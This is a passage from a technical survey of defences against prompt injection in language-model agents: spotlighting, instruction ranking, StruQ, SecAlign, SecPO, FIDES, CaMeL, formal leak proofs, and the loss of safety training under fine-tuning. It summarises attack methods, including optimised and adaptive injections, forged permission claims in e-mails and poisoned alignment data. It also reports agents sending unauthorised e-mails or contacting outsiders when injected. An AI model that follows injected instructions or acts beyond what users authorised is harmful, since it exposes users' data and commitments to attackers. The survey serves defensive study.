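The cheapest method needs no training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe a technique from Microsoft that alters untrusted text before the model reads it and explains the alteration in the system prompt. It comes in three versions:

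- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read.

The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injected instruction to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. Asking the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tasks, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate because the model made mistakes in decoding, a problem GPT-4 mostly avoided.

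All the injections were variations on one simple attack, so these rates are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version of spotlighting that inserts marks at fixed intervals, and found that the marks help mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the model has not really learned to recognise who wrote the text. According to the paper, this version will probably work poorly in some languages.

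Training can go further than marking. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, the user second and tool outputs last. The model is trained to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a visitor to the library's website can ask its assistant to answer in Spanish but can't cancel the builder's rules.

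For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed. They trained it to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool outputs.

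Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. However, the model got worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

Ranking also depends on the application labelling each piece of text correctly. If it pastes a web page into the user's message, an injection on that page gets the user's rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training then helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give privileged text more influence. Real applications may also need more ranks than OpenAI used. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations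 at the top as more severe than those at the bottom.

### StruQ and SecAlign

Much of the open research on this problem comes from Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and their collaborators at UC Berkeley. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) compares prompt injection to an old fault in the telephone system, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. People could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle that imitated a control tone, until telephone companies separated the two channels.

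StruQ imitates this separation in two steps. First, before the input reaches the model, a program puts the instruction and the data in different sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of the separators from the data so that an attacker can't forge the real boundary. Second, the researchers fine-tune the model on ordinary examples of instructions and answers. They leave half of the examples unchanged. In the rest, if there is a data section, they add an instruction from another example to it, sometimes after a fake answer and fake separators. The correct answer always responds only to the original instruction.

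Hand-written attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded up to 96% of the time without a defence and at most 2% of the time with StruQ. The models remained about as useful. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama's answers to an older model's 67.6% of the time, up from 67.2% without StruQ, while Mistral's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. But white-box attacks that optimised the injected text still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

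Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) explain in *SecAlign* that StruQ trains the model towards the right answer but never shows it the wrong one. A language model can produce so many different answers that making one more likely does little to make any other particular answer less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, using preference optimisation, a method developers already use to make models helpful and polite.

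Each pair comes from two ordinary training examples. Suppose one asks for a summary of a café review and the other asks for the capital of Norway. Adding the second question to the end of the review gives an input x with a simulated injection. The preferred answer y⁺ is the summary, which serves the user. The rejected answer y⁻ is "Oslo", which obeys the injection. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to label anything. Training then minimises this loss:

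L = −log σ( β log( P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

- P(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer y after reading x.
- P₀(y | x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The ratio P / P₀ measures how much training has raised or lowered the chance of that answer.
- β, which the researchers set to 0.1, determines how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to bring the loss down.
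- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1. Taking −log of it makes the loss small when training has favoured the summary over "Oslo".

At the start of training, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves the probability of the summary unchanged but lowers the log probability of "Oslo" by 20, the difference is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. In an experiment on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

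The strongest optimised attack succeeded 97% of the time against Llama 3 8B Instruct with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B Instruct the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Hand-written attacks never worked against SecAlign in this test, where every injection asked the model to print the same word. On SEP, a benchmark with about 9,100 different injections, they worked against SecAlign in 4% to 11% of cases, most often when the injection came at the start of the data. In SecAlign's training data, it had always come at the end.

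Chen and colleagues concluded that SecAlign "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks", but later tests did not support this. Alignment training can also help attackers. In a paper listed in AISec's 2025 programme, Shao and colleagues poisoned the alignment data to make injections more effective.

### Five vectors that a deployer can switch on or off

StruQ and SecAlign change the model for everyone who uses it, including people whose applications never read untrusted text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the protection optional in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, which also got a short talk at AISec.

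A token enters a model as a vector, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that word or piece of a word. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The researchers added five new vectors in front of the input, filled them with random numbers and trained only those, about 20,000 numbers in all. The loss is

L = −log P(y | t, x)

where t stands for the five vectors, x for an input that may include a simulated injection, and y for the answer the undefended model gave to the original input without the injection. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training used StruQ's mixture of clean and attacked examples, and took an hour on four A100 graphics processors.

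The model's provider would publish the vectors along with the model. An application could put them in front of an e-mail from a stranger and leave them out when its user wants help with a poem. Without them, the model works exactly as before. The provider can also process protected and unprotected requests together, so it doesn't have to run two versions of the model.

The researchers tested four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared DefensiveTokens with prompting and training defences. The prompting defences included a "sandwich", which repeats the user's task after the data, and an automated search for a protective system prompt. The training defences included StruQ, one version of which changed all the model's weights, and SecAlign, which changed a small set of added weights. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models, and every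 column except the last shows ASR. The optimised attack and the usefulness test both used AlpacaFarm. The usefulness test counts how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Defence | AlpacaFarm | Optimised attack | SEP | TaskTracker | CyberSecEval2 | InjecAgent | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 95 | 80 | 27 | 40 | 27 | 29.8 |
| Sandwich | 68 | 100 | 64 | 11 | 40 | 13 | 29.9 |
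| Searched prompt | 53 | 69 | 49 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21.4 |
| DefensiveTokens | 2 | 49 | 4 | 0.2 | 11 | 5 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, all weights | 0 | 29 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign | 0.6 | 37 | 14 | 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 28.7 |

DefensiveTokens did far better than prompting. They were nearly as effective as full training against hand-written attacks, with almost no loss of usefulness on average. They did less well against the optimised attack, where the attacker knows the vectors and has white-box access to the model. Training also outperformed them on InjecAgent, which tests whether an injection can make an agent call a harmful tool.

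Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With DefensiveTokens, the optimised attack succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1 but 74% on Qwen2.5. With SecAlign, the range was even wider, from 1% on Llama 3.1 to 82% on Falcon3, so its earlier results on two models did not reliably predict how it would perform on others. The CyberSecEval2 column is the least certain because that benchmark has only 55 cases.

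Prompts probably can't achieve the same effect, because the trained vectors are unlike those of any real word. The absolute values of their components sum to about 4,300 on average, compared with 34 for tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Placing the vectors after the input stopped every attack on AlpacaFarm, but Llama 3.1's usefulness fell from 29.1% to 5.1%. One vector was enough for the two Llama models, whereas Falcon3 still had an ASR of 70% with one and 5% with five. Using SecAlign's loss instead of StruQ's stopped all the hand-written attacks but made the model less useful, perhaps because a few vectors can't learn the harder task of avoiding particular answers.

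Chen and colleagues measured usefulness only by the quality of answers to single instructions and acknowledge that they don't know how DefensiveTokens affect other tasks. They did not test agent tasks, where the same group soon found a serious problem with SecAlign.

### What happened when the method reached agents

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the earlier tests. After this training, the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the agent benchmark, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

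One cause was that the simulated injections always came last, so the model learned to ignore the final instruction in its input. In an agent, the user's request often comes after several instructions in the system prompt, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty answer. The researchers fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the start of the data.

Meta-SecAlign also changed where the example answers came from. SecAlign had used answers from an old OpenAI model, and training on these shifted the new model towards an outdated style. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model writes both answers, one to the clean input and one to the injected instruction alone. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with only 15.5% with random positions but the old answers.

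The improvement over the original 59.8% is specific to this model, which tended to get stuck in loops or fail to produce a usable tool call. Three other models lost one or two points. The researchers released the weights and training code for the defended 8B and 70B models, so companies can use them and outsiders can attack them.

Outside researchers have found many problems with the defended model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested the 70B model as an e-mail assistant. In some cases the user asked only for a summary, while an incoming e-mail claimed that the assistant had permission to reply or said that an automatic reply would be fine. The assistant should not have replied, but the original Llama did so in about half of these cases and the defended version in 85% to 88%. On a separate set of injections, neither model sent an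 e-mail, but the defended one flagged only 55% of the injections to the user as suspicious, compared with 90% for the original.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist certain patterns of injection without teaching it to judge what the user had authorised. They also argue that no fixed policy can solve the problem. If an e-mail says that the head of department has approved a refund, an agent that always ignores such claims will reject genuine approvals, and one that accepts them can be fooled. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that spotlighting, instruction ranking, StruQ and SecAlign all protect the current prompt or the order of priority within it, but none of them represents the purpose for which a company deployed the agent.

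The Berkeley group defines the problem more narrowly. Its papers assume that the application already knows which text to trust, and that the model should never follow instructions in untrusted text. This fits an assistant that summarises web pages, but it fits less well when a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's e-mail.

### Adaptive attacks and the next version

Even within the narrower problem, Meta-SecAlign was much weaker than its results on fixed attacks suggested. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues defeated training-based defences almost every time. Chen and colleagues had themselves found that a white-box attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 70B Meta-SecAlign model, compared with 54% for SecAlign and 98% with no defence. In the current version of their paper, they cite the later attacks and concede that "PI [prompt injection] is not solved".

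Their more substantial reply is a new method, described in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The paper traces part of the weakness to P₀ in the loss above. Comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself is meant to preserve its usefulness, but that copy is undefended. When an input contains an injection, the comparison therefore keeps the model close to one that follows the attacker's instructions.

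SecPO replaces P₀(y | x) with P₀(y | x′), where x′ is the same input without the injection. This keeps the trained model close to how the original model would have behaved without the attack. Each example still pushes the weights in the same direction as the old loss did, but pushes harder where the injection had most changed the original model's preference. In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the old loss lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

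The researchers also trained the model on stronger attacks, which an automated search adapted to it during training. They had previously considered this method, called adversarial training, too expensive. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for Qwen3.6-27B without a defence and with each method. In the adaptive rows, an attack counts as successful if any of its permitted attempts worked.

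| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SEP, most successful of three adaptive attacks | 100 | 94.0 | 13.3 |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| DTaP, fixed attacks on realistic agent tasks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

The model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training. Injections that resemble the user's task, such as one asking for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wants a diagnosis, succeeded against it 12.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. This partly answers the criticism that such training stops only crude attacks, but the application still has to label the text as untrusted.

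The AgentDojo result comes from 80 cases, so 8.8% means seven successes, and the true rate could be nearly twice as high. The researchers who developed the defence also ran the adaptive attacks. These attacks differ from the one used in training, but SecAlign also looked strong in its developers' own tests. The main tests assume that the attacker can't see the weights, but the researchers have published them. They argue that attacks found using the weights tend to be gibberish that a simple filter can catch. The researchers also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning in training and testing, so it is unclear how well the method works on reasoning models.

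### Comparison with commercial models

Commercial developers train for the same separation. OpenAI used instruction ranking in GPT-4o mini, and Chen and colleagues found in a small test for the SecAlign paper that a simple hand-written attack worked on that model 1% of the time. The Meta-SecAlign paper has a broader comparison. For the commercial models, it places the injections in tool output, where those models should give them the lowest priority. All figures are percentages.

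| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo ASR | SEP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 59.8 | 14.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 84.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9 | 27.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 | 2.3 | 74.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted injections aimed at an agent's tools about as well as Meta-SecAlign did, but they often followed the injections in SEP. Those are mostly harmless extra questions, such as what a bed is for. A developer may reasonably care less about these than about an injection that makes an agent send an e-mail, so the danger to users is probably smaller than the last column suggests. All these attacks were also fixed in advance, and Meta-SecAlign's low scores on fixed attacks did not stay low under adaptive ones.

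The SecPO paper compares its model with newer commercial ones. On DTaP, the SecPO model had an ASR of 7.6%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, each model ran in different agent software, which can affect the result as much as the model does. Chen and colleagues also report that their model matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo under up to 800 adaptive attempts per task, though they estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred times larger. GPT-5.5 also has other protections that outsiders can't switch off, so they can't measure how much of its resistance comes from training.

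## Can the design of the system limit what an injection can do?

Developers can also assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and limit what happens next. In these designs, ordinary software around the model decides whether a tool may run, using rules that the wording of an e-mail cannot change. Boris Köpf argued for one such design, information-flow control, in his keynote at AISec 2026. According to his abstract, most current defences either offer no strong assurance or rely on people approving the agent's actions, which undermines its autonomy. In the memory tests of Das and colleagues, information-flow control reduced the attack success rate to zero but also stopped the assistant from replying to e-mail it had read.

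### Labels, and a rule before each tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES. They trust the user, the system prompt and the tools' descriptions, but assume that an attacker can change some of the data the tools fetch. Every piece of data gets two labels:

- The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an attacker could have written the data.
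- The secrecy label lists the people who may read it.

When data mix, the result is trusted only if every part was trusted, and only people who could read every part may read it. For integrity labels i₁ and i₂ and reader lists R₁ and R₂, the combined label is

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i = T only if i₁ = i₂ = T.

If Maria, Alice and Bob may read one document, and Alice, Bob and Carol may read another, only Alice and Bob may read a summary of both. It is difficult to tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole input.

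Before a tool runs, the application checks the labels against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Köpf co-wrote, uses two rules. A call passes the trusted-action rule if the model's input contained nothing untrusted when it chose the call. A call that sends data out passes the permitted-flow rule if every recipient may read the data. Sending data requires passing either rule, while other consequential actions, such as changing a password, must pass the trusted-action rule.

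### An untrusted message, then a file to send

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise a newsletter from an unknown sender and then send a budget file to Alice. Anyone may read the newsletter, but only Maria and Alice may read the budget.

1. Maria's request enters the model's input. The context is trusted.
2. The assistant reads the newsletter. The context becomes untrusted and stays that way.
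3. Maria asks for the budget to go to Alice. The newsletter is still in the input, so the model's request to send the file gets the label (U, {Maria, Alice}).
4. The application checks the rules. The call fails the trusted-action rule but passes the permitted-flow rule, because Alice may read the file. The e-mail goes out.

If an injection in the newsletter made the model address the file to an attacker, the call would fail both rules. But the application would also block an e-mail to Maria's accountant, who isn't on the file's reader list, even if Maria had asked for it. The same request would have passed before the assistant read the newsletter. The rules also don't prevent an injection from making the assistant send Alice the budget without Maria asking, since Alice is allowed to read it.

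FIDES avoids many unnecessary refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's input. It stores the newsletter in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools reads the newsletter and puts a summary in another variable. The main model's context stays trusted, so Maria can still send the budget to her accountant.

Sometimes the main model needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an e-mail asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might still control which answer it gives, but a single bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on the answer.

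Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent that puts everything in one input. Completion is measured on tasks without an attack and averaged equally over the benchmark's four environments.

| Agent | Rules enforced | Successful injections | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 84 |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 42 |
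| FIDES | No | 21 | 61 |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50 |

Hiding text stopped most injections, but only enforcing the rules stopped all of them. The paper's main reported gain of 8% is over a basic agent that also enforces the rules. FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

The zeros also depend on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company must label its data without knowing where attacks will arrive. They also excluded some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including actions the policy allowed. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

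### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates planning from reading more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For Maria's two requests, made together, the steps would be:

1. A planning model sees only Maria's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the newsletter, has it summarised, fetches the budget and sends it to Alice.
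2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the newsletter to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools and returns a summary.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An injection in the newsletter can corrupt the summary but can't add a step, because the program is already written. This separation isn't enough if Maria asks for the file to go to the contact named in the newsletter. The program then follows her request, but the attacker chooses the address. CaMeL has to catch this at step 4, where a policy can deny the call because the address came from an untrusted source or because its owner isn't allowed to read the file.

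Researchers with competing designs reran CaMeL and confirmed that its policies matter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with the model MiMo-v2.5 and policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The competing system completed 59 and blocked nearly every attack.

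These completion figures may underestimate CaMeL. Kolluri and colleagues put the reduction in completed tasks in the original CaMeL and FIDES papers at up to 30%, a smaller loss than the 29 of 97 suggests. CaMeL's performance also depends on how researchers set it up. Its planner writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include the format, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL performed reasonably only when it was added. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

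CaMeL's own evaluation counted two injections as successful. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, in one the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, a case CaMeL's developers consider outside its threat model. In the other, the benchmark wrongly scored a word-for-word quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack. Other systems based on information flow had trouble with the same cases. If a user delegates a decision to a document, labels can show where the instruction came from but not whether the user would approve of it.

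### Rules generated for the task

Someone has to write the policies, and one policy rarely suits every task. In his keynote at AISec 2025, Eugene Bagdasarian pointed out that booking a trip requires different controls from answering an e-mail. He proposed basing the controls on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, applied to five properties: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be passed on. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist who is treating the patient, but sending them to the patient's employer would usually violate the norms.

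In Bagdasarian's design, a language model works out the current context from trusted information and writes restrictions on tools and data for the task. A separate policy engine then enforces them deterministically. For Maria's request, the restrictions might allow one e-mail with the budget attached, addressed only to Alice, and an injection that arrives later can't change them.

The model can still write a bad policy, which the engine would enforce as strictly as a good one. Bagdasarian called the design promising but listed open problems, including how to establish which context to trust, how to collect social norms and what to do when the context is ambiguous.

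Nikolaou and colleagues also use a language model to turn written requirements into rules, but their rules can cover a whole plan. CaMeL normally checks one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path before running any tool. If a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the planner gets the failing path and can add the missing step. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

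### What researchers have proved

A policy can work as written and still let information leak, so it helps to define security against injection. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. This requirement is too strict for a calendar assistant that is supposed to tell people when its user is free.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan and have the same monitor, the software that allows or denies tool calls, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. A leak occurs when the attacker sends the same messages in two runs and sees different results because the user's secrets differ. If leaks(A) is the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart using agent A, the real agent is relatively secure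 when

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent).

Suppose Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that gets the calendar without a meeting request leaks nothing extra, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injection also gets a password-reset code, the agent fails the test, because no message would make the reference agent reveal the code.

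Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if its monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The result holds for every plan, and its three main conditions are that each injection makes only one call, that the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's replies, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

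The paper also gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Some of the positive verdicts apply only to the attack in the example. The table shows several verdicts that are relevant to real designs.

| Design | Does an injection add a leak? |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before reading untrusted text | No |
| Withdraw it after reading untrusted text | Yes |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Yes, because the injection can use the approval first |
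| User approves the exact message | Not through content, but possibly through timing |
| Mark untrusted text, as in spotlighting | Yes, unless the model respects the marks |
| CaMeL-style separation and tags | No, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| The same, but the plan branches on an untrusted answer | Yes |

The last leak occurs because the tags track data but not decisions. A corrupted answer can make the plan send a harmless "1" or "0", and which one it sends reveals something secret. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol did not analyse it. FIDES has a similar limitation. Costa and colleagues prove that it controls direct flows of data, but an attacker who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions.

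Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed all of Dongol's theorems. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of an agent, so a company has to make sure its software matches this model. For example, every tool call must go through the monitor, and a refused call must have no effect that the attacker can see. The framework also covers only agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, not those whose language model chooses each call as it goes.

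Relative security covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that makes an agent delete a file without revealing anything. A useless agent whose monitor refuses everything satisfies it. A serious leak can also count as secure. If a task lets an attacker guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right, an injection that reveals the whole secret is secure by this definition, because for any two possible secrets some guess would have told them apart. Dongol gives a stricter definition under which this case is not secure, and withdrawing the tools satisfies that definition too.

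### Will agents always fall for injections?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their case against fixed policies on three premises:

- Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts outside the message, such as whether a manager really approved a refund.
- The agent can verify only some of those facts before it has to act.
- An attacker can sometimes make a false case look exactly like a genuine one.

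Suppose the agent observes the same input o in an attack and in a genuine request, and acts on it with probability p. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more intelligent agent would face the same limit, because it would have no information that distinguishes the two cases.

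The theorem is valid, but it proves less than the paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, suggests. It shows that an agent can't be both perfectly safe and perfectly useful when an attack looks the same as a genuine request. An agent that never acts on unverified claims has p = 0 and doesn't fall for these attacks, but it also blocks every such genuine request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also say the theorem doesn't show that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. If the agent can check the approval in a reliable finance system, the two cases no longer look the same.

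The two errors may also have very different costs. Suppose a share q of these requests are attacks, paying a false refund costs H, and blocking a genuine one costs C. Blocking is cheaper on average when qH > (1 − q)C. If paying a false refund costs $1,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $10, the agent should block the request or ask for confirmation once more than about 1% of these requests are attacks.

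Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show how badly models can judge context. They tested an e-mail assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker's initial messages got the assistant to send an e-mail in 0.67% of the scenarios. When an attacking model revised the messages after each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7%, usually by making a false claim of permission look like the user's own words. However, the assistant's instructions let it decide when sending was appropriate, and no separate software restricted the sending tool, so the experiment tests the model's judgement and not the defences in this section.

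Supporters of deterministic rules can answer that their software doesn't need to judge context. The trusted-action rule would have blocked all of those e-mails, because it depends on where the text came from and not on whether its claims are plausible. This answer is good for actions that an outsider's message should never trigger, but weaker under the permitted-flow rule, which would allow a reply containing only information the sender already had. For example, replying "confirmed" reveals no secret but could commit the user to a contract.

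The reply also leaves someone to decide which sources to trust, who may read each file and which actions matter. The rules block some legitimate work too, including the tasks FIDES lost. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian favour combining a model that reasons about context with a separate layer that verifies claims.

Another of their tests suggests that explicit rules help even without such a layer. A colleague's message combined an authorised task with a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a rule that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

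### The costs, and harms that break no rule

The number of tasks lost depends on how often an agent must use what it reads to choose its next step. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as requiring this, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Some of these failures are deliberate. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

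Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the loss, because real agents without such rules often need human approval for consequential actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES asked only when a call broke a rule, and needed about 19 approvals with a similar completion rate. Without human approval, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and a version of FIDES that told the model about the rules completed 59.1%.

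The newer version can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also removes protection against anything harmful in the e-mail that the user overlooked. The researchers assume that people will recognise and stop malicious actions, although they acknowledge that frequent requests can lead users to approve them without thinking.

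The computation needed varies with the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent, while the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

Developers also have to maintain the labels and policies as tools change. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features that make it difficult to prove in advance where data can flow. A wrong label can undo the protection even when the model works correctly. For example, if a calendar accepts invitations from strangers but the application labels calendar entries as trusted, an injection in an invitation passes the trusted-action rule.

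Even when the labels are correct, an attack can still succeed by changing only content. For example, an injection can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the application will deliver it because showing Maria a summary breaks no rule. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision, but that would block any task that passes on what an outsider wrote. In the tests on computer-using agents, false content on the screen could still mislead an agent whose plan was intact. An additional check by other models missed some of these attacks, and widening it to catch more also blocked more harmless work.

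## What happens to safeguards when a model is retrained, and can it be locked?

Companies often fine-tune a model for their own work, for example to answer questions about their products. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's tendency to refuse, and the new examples rarely include requests it should refuse, so little in the training preserves that tendency. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that a very small number of harmful examples largely undid safety training that had used thousands or millions of examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to give harmful answers.

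### Harmless data and a noisy test

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to study this loss in their LLMSEC paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, but first had to find out how reliably they could measure it. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of general instructions and answers. They used 14,624 examples from each, with no safety-related questions. Each run went through the data five times, and they saved a copy of the model after each pass. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training.

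They tested the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests that got such help.

Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A researcher who ran each of two defences once could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real improvement.

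Repeated tests of a single copy also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning. One copy of Llama scolded the user for a racist request in one answer and complied in another. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Llama complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped enough that a single run could show the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

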